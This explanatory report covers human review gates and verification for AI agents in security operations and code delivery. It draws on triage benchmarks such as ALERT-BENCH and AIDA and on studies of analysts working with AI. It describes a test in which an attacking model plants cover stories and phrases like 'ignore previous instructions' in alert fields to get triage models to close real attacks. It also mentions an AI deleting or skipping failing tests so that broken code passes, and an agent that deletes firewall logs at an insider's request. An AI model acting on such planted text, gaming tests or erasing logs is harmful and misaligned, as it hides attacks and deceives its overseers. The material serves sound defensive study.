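# Verification steps and human review gates for AI in security operations and software delivery

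## How review gates work in security operations and software delivery

A review gate is a point in a workflow where an action cannot take effect until a person or a program approves it. Gates are ordinary office practice. For example, a manager countersigns a large payment, and a programmer waits for a colleague to read a change before it joins the shared code. Gates matter more now that AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over several steps, do much of the work that passes through them. Agents sort alerts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. They also write software and run commands on live systems. Because an agent can act faster than a person can follow, the harm a mistake can do depends on where the gates are and what share of errors they stop.

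### One security alert, from detection to response

When an employee reports an email as phishing, the report raises an alert, and someone has to decide whether to dismiss it or escalate it to an analyst. Security teams call this first decision triage. Microsoft sells an AI agent that does it inside Defender, its security product. When the alert appears, the agent examines the email and related data. It closes the alert itself if it judges it a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat real. In both cases it records its reasoning and the evidence it used.

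Alerts that the agent escalates go to an analyst, but nobody has to approve the agent's dismissals. An analyst can look up a dismissed alert and change the verdict, but only if something prompts them to look. A mistaken dismissal can leave an attacker undisturbed, which is worse than the analyst time wasted on a mistaken escalation.

If the threat was real and the employee opened the attachment, the analyst may isolate the laptop, which cuts it off from the network so that an attacker can no longer control it or move on to other machines. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the analyst needs a specific role to do this, and must type a comment and confirm. The triage agent's required permissions cover reading data and managing alerts, but do not include that role. Other set-ups automate isolation. *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a set of customer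 instructions from the security company Red Canary, describes an automated sequence that can isolate a computer, with an optional "Require Approval" box.

Defender can also remove malicious files, and customers choose how much of this to automate. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes settings ranging from full automation to approval for every file. Intermediate settings require approval only for files in operating-system folders, or only for files outside temporary folders. Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. This figure comes from the vendor, compares customers who chose their own settings, and does not include how many harmless files were also removed.

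### One code change, from pull request to deployment

On GitHub, a service where many teams keep their code, a developer can ask an AI agent called Copilot cloud agent to fix a bug. GitHub lets the agent write to only one branch, a separate version of the code, so the main version stays unchanged. Before finishing, the agent scans its code for security flaws and checks any new outside packages for known malware and serious vulnerabilities. It also searches for secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) and gets an AI review of its changes. The result is a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the main code.

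The automated tests come next. They run in workflows, scripts that GitHub executes automatically. A workflow may hold secrets or permission to change the repository, so running unreviewed code there is risky even if nobody merges it. By default, a person with write access must therefore also press a button before the workflows start. GitHub tells that person to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval requirement to learn sooner whether the agent's code passes its tests (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

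A person then reviews the change. GitHub advises reviewers of AI-written code to run tests and scanners first, then ask whether the code solves the right problem and whether the packages it requires exist. Reviewers should also check whether the AI deleted or skipped failing tests instead of fixing them, which can let broken code pass. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the developer who asked for the work cannot approve it either.

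Teams can set further conditions for the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists options that include a set number of approving reviews, passing tests, and a successful deployment to a staging environment, which is a copy of the live system used for trials. After the merge, the team deploys the new version to the live system. It can require one more approval at this stage, as the last chance to stop a fault before it reaches users.

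### Four kinds of gate

Some gates apply a verify-before-act rule, which requires checking a claim or proposed action against evidence before changing anything. In triage, a verdict of "false alarm" must cite the log entries or message details that support it. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model that makes an error may also write a fluent justification for it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends confirming critical facts against multiple sources and comparing agents' reports with system logs.

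When a gate covers a single action, the agent proposes a step, such as isolating a laptop or starting a workflow, and waits for approval. The approver sees one step at a time and may not see where the sequence is heading. The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Defender treats a file removal as rejected if nobody approves it within seven days. This can leave malware in place, although rejection by default would be the cautious choice for most software.

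When reviewers check finished work, as in a pull request, they can see the whole result. The work must stay separate from the live system until the review is over, and a branch does this well. If an agent works directly on a live database, any damage happens before the reviewer sees the work.

Limits on access work without anyone having to judge each action. Copilot cloud agent, for example, lacks the access to push to the main branch, whatever anyone asks it to do. But these limits cannot separate good changes from bad ones within the permitted area, and permissions also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts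 and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

### Instructions and enforced gates

A developer can write an instruction such as "never delete logs" in the text that an agent receives at the start of its work. The agent will often follow the instruction, but it may misread it or encounter other text that conflicts with it. An enforced gate relies on access rights or software outside the model. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to delete logs, an attempt to delete them fails.

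The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies illustrate the difference with a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies propose enforced controls that would keep agents in areas with no write access to logs and hold any request to delete records until a person approves it. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. If the agent decided, the same mistake that made an action risky could also lead it to skip approval.

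Depending on its settings, however, a gate that a team believes is enforced may be only a convention that most people follow. On GitHub, the rules for a protected branch don't apply to administrators by default, so an agent using an administrator's credentials could also be exempt. GitHub also treats a required test as satisfied if its status is "skipped". Any person or program with write access can set a test's status, unless the team specifies which application the result must come from.

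### Why reversibility matters

Approving everything by hand would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The six agencies suggest sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards accordingly. They propose approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a human for high-stakes ones. In later advice on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

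Reversibility matters so much because it determines how much harm a gate's mistakes can do. A light gate is enough for an action that takes a minute to undo, and the delay from a slow one may do more harm than the errors it catches. The gate is the only protection against a wrong action that nobody can undo.

A sensible policy considers the target of an action as well as its type, because the same action can be harmless on one machine and cause an outage on another. An analyst can release an isolated laptop at any time, but Microsoft warns that an isolated device may fail to recover if the network uses web proxies, which are servers that relay traffic to the internet. Microsoft also notes that isolating a server that hosts virtual machines blocks traffic to all of them. In software delivery, a team can reverse a merged change with another change, but if the faulty version exposed a password,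 someone still has to replace the password.

Two practices older than AI help with actions that are hard to undo. A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it, for example by listing the files it would delete. A staging deployment similarly tries out a change on a copy of the live system, though the copy may differ from the live system in a way that matters. The two-person rule requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. GitHub has an optional setting that requires someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it. This prevents a developer from getting approval for a harmless version and then adding something else.

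### Counting a gate's errors

Three rates describe how well a gate works. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that it stops. The false-negative rate is the share of those items that it lets through, so it equals one minus the catch rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it stops. (When Microsoft's agent labels an alert "False Positive", the mistake belongs to the detector that raised the alert. Here it belongs to the gate.)

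In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The review gate has a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it stops 8 dangerous actions (0.80 × 10) and about 20 harmless ones (0.02 × 990 = 19.8).

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |

About 20 of the 28 stopped actions, or 71%, are false alarms. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same gate would produce about 25 false alarms for every dangerous action it caught. A reviewer might then easily start approving actions without checking them carefully.

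Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The gate makes the right call on about 978 of the 1,000 actions (97.8%), but a gate that approved everything would be right on 990 (99%) and stop nothing dangerous. A claim that a tool is "98% accurate" therefore means little without the catch rate and the false-positive rate.

If one review gate catches 80% of dangerous actions, an average of 2 out of 10 get through. Adding a second gate that also catches 80% reduces the average to 0.4, provided its misses are independent of the first gate's. Independence is a strong assumption, and if both gates miss the same actions, 2 still get through.

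### Automation bias

A machine's output influences the people who check it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In commission errors, people act on bad advice, as when an analyst isolates a healthy server because the agent classified the alert as real. In omission errors, people miss problems the tool did not flag, as when a reviewer overlooks a flaw because the scanner did not detect it.

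Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that the response rate was far higher among the volunteers who had only the flight instruments. Newer work on AI has similar findings. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that rejecting an output at a review gate should take no more work than approving it.

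Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found commission and omission errors equally common in both groups. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. These findings weaken the case for the two-person rule, at least where both people rely on the same automated verdict. They are also a concern for a SOC whose agent closes alerts without showing them to anyone. However, the findings come from an aviation study and may not apply to security analysts, and Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

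The remedies they list include giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly before they accept its answer. Some researchers also propose "reliance drills", which test whether staff still notice when the AI is wrong. Skills may also fade. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

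## AI agents sorting security alerts: the ALERT-BENCH experiment

When an agent can close alerts by itself, a SOC needs to know how many alerts from real attacks it closes. SOCs rarely learn this from daily work, because few people reopen a closed alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured it on recorded logs, where they knew in advance which alerts came from an attack. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their own design, AIDA, dismissed 3.1%.

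### How the test works

ALERT-BENCH uses a public set of computer and network logs in which events that belong to attacks are labelled. The researchers replayed these logs in their original order through Wazuh, a live log-search system of the kind SOCs use. Wazuh raises an alert when a log entry matches one of its rules, and it lets an analyst search the surrounding activity. The researchers counted an alert as an attack alert if it matched a labelled event and as harmless otherwise. The agents could not see the labels.

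The main recording covers four days, during which an attacker scans a company's systems for weaknesses and tries to gain administrator rights. The researchers drew a fixed sample of 1,247 alerts from it, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Of the attack alerts, 126 came from directory enumeration, in which an attacker requests a long list of guessed page addresses to see which exist. Another 94 came from a scan for flaws in WordPress, a program that runs websites. Only three came from scans for other services, and two from the attempt to gain administrator rights.

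An agent started with one alert and had to find its own evidence to decide whether to dismiss or escalate it. It could look up other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for a user name or network address, count alerts, and look for unusual patterns. All five approaches used the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Each approach handled every alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations.

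| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
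| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Several of these counts are calculations from the rates and totals that Tsegai and colleagues published, so they may be off by one.

The simplest approach, Direct-Prompt, did best, and more computing did not help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,100 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,400 and missed the most attacks.

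The five approaches did not all miss the same attack alerts, and together they escalated 199 of the 225. A SOC could run all five and escalate every alert that any of them flagged, but it would pay for five agents and its analysts would also receive 143 harmless alerts. The misses also overlapped more than they would by chance. All five approaches missed 26 attack alerts, compared with about 9 if their misses had been independent.

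### Why the accuracy of closed alerts misleads

Direct-Prompt caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts (59.6%) and escalated about one harmless alert. It dismissed the other 1,112 alerts, of which 1,021 were harmless and 91 came from the attack, so about 92% of its dismissals were correct.

Closing every alert unread would have scored 82%, because 82% of the alerts in the sample were harmless. A SOC manager who checks only closed alerts would see just the 92% and might be satisfied with it.

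The problem is worse in a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or 10 in every 100,000, were linked to true attacks. An agent with Direct-Prompt's miss rate would dismiss about 4 of those 10, and 99.996% of its dismissals would be correct. If it dismissed all 10, that figure would still be 99.99%. Someone checking closed alerts at random would have to read about 25,000 of them to find one of the 4 missed attacks.

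Agreement with human analysts has the same weakness. CrowdStrike, a security company, advertises that its triage agent agreed with its experts' decisions more than 98% of the time. The agent may be very good, but this figure does not show what share of attacks it dismissed.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend that developers of alert filters report how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed false-negative rate. To measure that rate, a SOC needs attacks whose alerts it can identify. It can replay old incidents or stage attacks on its own systems, then count how many of the resulting alerts the agent escalates. Sampling closed alerts can turn up individual mistakes, but it's a poor way to estimate the false-negative rate.

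### What went wrong in the investigations

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to see what the agents searched for, what came back and how they decided. The researchers found three patterns.

**Empty searches.** The agents often treated a search that found nothing as a sign that nothing was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrongly dismissed attack alerts came from investigations that retrieved no records.

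An empty search result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. In directory enumeration, for example, the attacker may request each guessed URL only once. A search for that URL finds only the alert the agent already has, while a search for the attacker's IP address could find the attacker's other requests. In a later test, AIDA missed an attack this way.

The habit of dismissing alerts when searches find no records is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. Some alerts may be difficult in ways that make both an empty search and a wrong verdict more likely, so the figures do not prove that empty searches caused all these errors. Searching for longer did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two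 empty results.

In both Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, the model checks its first verdict in the same context that holds its searches and earlier reasoning. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

The effect of review on the agents' decisions depended on the method. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and the number of harmless alerts it escalated rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed correct escalations, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had. A SOC that adds "check your answer" to an agent's prompt should therefore measure whether the answers improve.

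In four of the five approaches, the agents had less evidence when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one. It would make sense to investigate more thoroughly before a dismissal, since a closed alert may get no further look. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. The fifth approach, Direct-Prompt, showed no difference.

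### How AIDA works

AIDA, short for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis, divides the work among four components. Three of them are language-model agents with different instructions: a Strategist, an Adversary and a Judge. The fourth, the Executor, is an ordinary program that runs the searches. They share a record called the Investigation Ledger, to which they can add entries but in which they cannot overwrite anything. (Protecting such records against tampering is a separate problem, which comes up later with audit trails.)

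1. The Strategist reads the alert and asks for up to five searches. The Executor runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. This keeps a broken search from looking like an empty one.

2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict, citing the ledger entries that support it and giving its confidence. If it has used up its searches, it must propose a verdict from the evidence it has. The next agent therefore has a definite claim to examine.

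3. The Adversary sees the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that some specific piece of evidence is missing. It can also agree. It runs no searches of its own.

4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It either decides or sends the case back with a note of what to look for, and it must decide by the third round. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

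Tsegai and colleagues illustrate the process with a harmless alert about an employee's email account. The Strategist found seven successful logins within three minutes from one internal address, and proposed with 95% confidence that this was an attack. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger held no failed logins or logins from outside the network, and that a reconnecting mail program could produce the same pattern. The Judge dismissed the alert.

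On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts (a false-negative rate of 3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five older approaches, and 99.3% of its dismissals were correct. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents, roughly as much as Chain-of-Verification. At that price, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would spend about $1,100 a day.

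### Which parts of AIDA made the difference

To find out what each role contributes, the researchers reran the system with roles removed (an ablation) on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
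| Strategist and Adversary, no Judge | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge, no Adversary | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens, but the full system escalated fewer harmless alerts. Only the benefit of having a Judge was statistically significant. The version without an Adversary performed about as well as the full system, so the experiment doesn't show that the Adversary's independent challenge is worth the extra tokens.

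The main test supports the same conclusion. The Judge overruled the Strategist in 31 of 1,247 cases, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had chosen to escalate. It did not rescue any missed attacks. The Strategist had already caught all 218 before its decisions were challenged, so the whole fall in the false-negative rate, from 40.4% to 3.1%, came from the first stage.

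The Strategist did much better than Direct-Prompt, although both used the same model. Its instructions may explain part of the difference. They say that missing evidence does not make an alert harmless, that the alert's own text may be the only clue, and that the Strategist should "treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision". Its larger number of permitted searches and tidier record of the results could also have helped. Tsegai and colleagues do not report a test of Direct-Prompt with the same instructions, though it would be inexpensive to run, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement a SOC could get by rewriting a prompt.

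The later stages may matter more with other models. When AIDA ran on GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights anyone can download, extra rounds of investigation corrected seven wrong proposals and made no correct ones wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong. AIDA's overall results also depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3.5 9B, it caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, the same as with GPT-4.1, but it caught only 33 with GPT-OSS 120B and 5 with Llama 3.1 8B.

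AIDA's stricter rule for dismissals is an instruction to the model. Software enforces the order of the steps and the format of the answers, but nothing outside the model stops the Judge from closing an alert on weak evidence.

### How far the results carry

The attack in the main test was unusually easy to separate from normal activity. Two Wazuh rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and, in this sample, no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 220 attack alerts with no needless escalations, slightly better than AIDA. Such a filter would be no use on a network where broken links and harmless web crawlers set off the same rules, and the agents had no information showing that it would work here. Still, the filter's result means that AIDA's score mostly reflects how well it recognises noisy scanning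 of a web server.

AIDA did worse on the rarer parts of the attack. It missed all three alerts from the scans for other services and one of the two from the attempt to gain administrator rights. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion about either activity, although a SOC would least like to miss an alert about an attempt to gain administrator rights. AIDA probably couldn't have avoided three of its seven misses using the alert's text alone, because an otherwise identical log line appeared elsewhere in the recording with the opposite label.

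The researchers designed AIDA after studying how the older approaches failed on these 1,247 alerts, then tested it on the same alerts. They tuned its instructions on a separate set of 170 alerts, but those came from the same recording. A second recording with different attack activity provided a better test. With no changes to the system, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and both recordings belong to the same family of data.

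The share of alerts sent to analysts would also change in practice. AIDA sent them 18.4% of alerts, close to the 18% of the sample that were attacks. In a SOC with 10 attack alerts per 100,000, AIDA would, at the same error rates, send analysts nearly 1,200 harmless alerts along with the 10 real ones. The queue would still be almost 99% shorter, but analysts might stop looking closely because most of the remaining alerts would be harmless. The experiment did not involve human analysts, and the next section covers their work with AI.

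These figures count alerts, and one attack can set off many. All 225 attack alerts came from a single campaign, so an analyst who received the 134 that Direct-Prompt escalated would very likely have noticed it. A 40% miss rate is much more dangerous when an intruder sets off only one or two alerts.

### Other tests of AI triage

The five older approaches may have done poorly because they used GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested triage with Google's much newer Gemini 4 in a simulated company, and counted whole attacks instead of alerts. The system in front of the model had detected 39 attacks. For 12 of them (31%), Gemini 4 closed every alert as harmless, leaving none for an analyst to see. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 (44%). Both models removed about 90% of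 the harmless alerts, and a buyer would be more likely to hear that figure.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, where they supplied the relevant network recording with each alert. On a set of 100 alerts, GPT-5 judged 98 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 correctly. This fits the idea that finding the evidence is harder than judging it, but the comparison can't show that conclusively because the models and data also differ from those in ALERT-BENCH. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 was 97% accurate but missed one of the five attacks.

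Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on 794 cases that it built from past incidents. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent caught 97.1% of attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts, though the paper's breakdown by type of attack implies that the second figure is nearer 69%. The agent errs towards escalation, which the scoring also rewards by weighting missed attacks more heavily. In the attack cases, the agent found only 41.9% of the facts that an investigator should have discovered beyond the alert itself. It therefore often reached the right verdict on an incomplete investigation, and an analyst who relied on its report could miss part of what the attacker had done.

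Two benchmarks test related skills but not the decision to dismiss or escalate an alert. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions on malware and threat reports. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), agents answer questions by searching 57 tables of security logs.

Agents that can respond to attacks can also make the opposite mistake and act against harmless targets. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models tools to isolate computers, block web domains and reset user accounts during a simulated attack. The models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the simulations. Depending on the model, they had looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. The scoring penalised wrong actions but not a failure to stop the attacker, so these figures do not show how often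 the models did too little. They do suggest that a rule such as AIDA's, which requires more evidence for dismissing an alert, should be changed for agents that can isolate machines, so that the action requires the stronger evidence.

None of the attackers in ALERT-BENCH was trying to fool an AI. Canale tested what happens when an attacker does try, by having another model write text for fields that an attacker controls, such as a file path or the stated reason for an action. The attacking model received each verdict and could try again. Obvious commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised the program for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, the smaller Gemini model had closed 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated, and Gemini 4 had closed 17%. A Judge that dismisses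 an alert because of a harmless explanation could be open to the same trick if the attacker wrote the explanation.

Canale's remedy is an enforced gate, in which a program scores each alert for risk and sends those at 0.9 or above, along with certain rare and severe warnings, straight to an analyst. The model can close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations with better detection rules, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, and harmless alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it dismissed four attacks. More attacks were lost before triage, as the whole system detected 14 of 81 attacks of types that the detection rules had not been tuned for.

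## Security analysts working with AI: field studies and an experiment

The triage tests in the last section ran without human analysts. In many SOCs, though, an analyst reads the AI's report before closing a case or acting on it, so an AI error does harm only if the analyst misses it. Researchers have measured how much faster analysts work with AI and recorded what they use it for, but there is far less evidence on how often analysts notice its errors.

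### The Cloud Security Alliance experiment

*Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a randomised experiment that compared analysts with and without an AI tool. The paper is from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The tool came from Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents to SOCs.

The 148 participants worked in SOCs or incident response, and each investigated the same two simulated alerts. One group used Dropzone's tool, and the other used Amazon GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, conventional products for detecting threats and searching logs. The first alert concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage. The second concerned failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts, and suggested that an attacker was trying stolen passwords. According to Dropzone AI, both alerts had already passed triage, so the participants were doing the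 fuller investigation that follows escalation.

In *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), the Alliance scored an answer as accurate if the participant correctly judged whether the case needed further action. To score completeness, the researchers checked each answer against seven criteria drawn from experts' model answers and gave no credit for criteria only partly met.

| | With Dropzone's tool | Without it |
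|---|---|---|
| Average time, first alert | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Average time, second alert | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Accuracy, first alert | 97% | 68% |
| Accuracy, second alert | 85% | 63% |
| Fall in completeness from first alert to second | 16% | 29% |

Assisted analysts therefore finished 45% and 61% faster. The Alliance also advertises that they were "22–29% more accurate", meaning percentage points. The gap was 29 points on the first alert and 22 on the second. But a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) gives the two figures in the opposite order, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts the unassisted group's accuracy at 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The figures in the table are probably right, because both the Alliance and Dropzone give them and they match the headline.

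The Alliance attributes the fall in completeness to fatigue. Unassisted analysts' descriptions of their steps also became 27% shorter on the second alert, while assisted analysts' became 7% longer. But the two alerts differed, and the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly without the tool. The unassisted group had also worked an average of 105 minutes before starting the second alert, compared with 58 for the assisted group. Some of the tool's protection against fatigue may come from finishing the first alert sooner, which would still be a benefit.

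Dropzone AI states in *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study, so it had a stake in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance states that its own analysts analyzed the data and that Dropzone, a corporate member, had no influence on the content. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups more trustworthy than most vendor figures, but two alerts are a small basis for judging a tool that has to handle hundreds of kinds of alert.

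The published accounts don't report the tool's own accuracy on the two alerts or describe any condition in which it was made to give a wrong verdict. On the second alert, 15% of assisted analysts reached the wrong conclusion. The tool may have misled them, or they may have rejected or misread a correct report. The experiment measures how much the tool helps, but it can't show how well analysts catch AI errors.

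Both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4. These ratings don't settle whether the assisted group over-relied on the tool, because analysts who followed a mostly correct tool without checking it could have given the same ones. Virtualization Review nevertheless took them as a sign that the group was not over-relying on it. More worryingly, the unassisted analysts were just as confident even though they were wrong about a third of the time. A SOC that asks analysts to seek a second opinion only when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

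### What analysts asked GPT-4

Researchers need more than an experiment of a few hours to see how people use AI once it is part of the job. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts worked for the security company eSentire in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. One author also worked there.

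The analysts mostly used GPT-4 to make sense of data. About 31% of the queries asked about commands, such as what an unfamiliar line in a log would do. SC Magazine UK also lists editing reports and analysing malware among the main uses. Only 4% of the queries asked for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that worked with eSentire, says in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them decide for themselves.

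It is partly reassuring that the analysts kept the formal decision, but a decision can depend on an explanation. If GPT-4 describes a malicious command as a routine software update, the analyst may close the alert without having asked for a verdict. The query logs record what analysts asked, but not how often the answers were right or whether anyone checked them.

The pattern may also reflect the type of tool. Analysts used GPT-4 as a chatbot and had to give it the data themselves, whereas an agent that searches the logs and writes a complete report will include a verdict whether or not the analyst wants one.

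### An agent in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built such an agent during 14 months in the SOC of a large university. The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, two full-time analysts and two managers. Two doctoral students joined as entry-level analysts, worked regular shifts, and designed the agent around their own work. They used it on their own cases first. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, who could choose whether to use it.

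Much of the work was looking things up. When an alert involves a suspicious internet address, the agent checks that address's reputation and searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it. It then finds which device was using the internal address at the time and who owns the device. Each search depends on the previous result. An analyst doing this by hand spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The agent does the copying and drafts a report in the format analysts already use.

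The agent can use only a fixed list of read-only tools, so it cannot change anything in the SOC's systems. This enforced gate restricts the agent's actions but does not prevent it from reaching a wrong conclusion. An analyst could still close an alert from a real attack because of a mistaken report.

Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues found that accuracy alone did not win analysts over, and that how easily they could verify the output seemed to matter most. During the trial, the researchers made the agent save a screenshot of each page it looked up, so that analysts could compare its account with the original. Screenshots can reveal that the agent misreported a search result, but they are less useful when it searched for the wrong thing, a common problem in ALERT-BENCH.

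The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per case, although this relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Analysts may have reused the reports because they had checked that they were correct, or because checking had become a formality. An agent that tended to judge cases harmless would also produce many reusable reports, but would occasionally miss something serious.

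Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions, including the order of its searches and when to drop a line of inquiry. Those who shaped the agent more became more comfortable trusting it. That is desirable if their changes made it more accurate, but people may also trust a routine more just because it is familiar. An experiment could separate these explanations, but Banstola and colleagues considered controlled experiments infeasible in a working SOC, where they wanted to disturb the analysts as little as possible.

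Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, report a similar move from scepticism to regular use over six months at a multinational company, where security staff helped design the tools. They also cite an earlier study in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool for explaining AI output, and the tool did not make them more accurate. Explanations that are easy to check may also need to fit the analyst's existing work, as the university's reports did.

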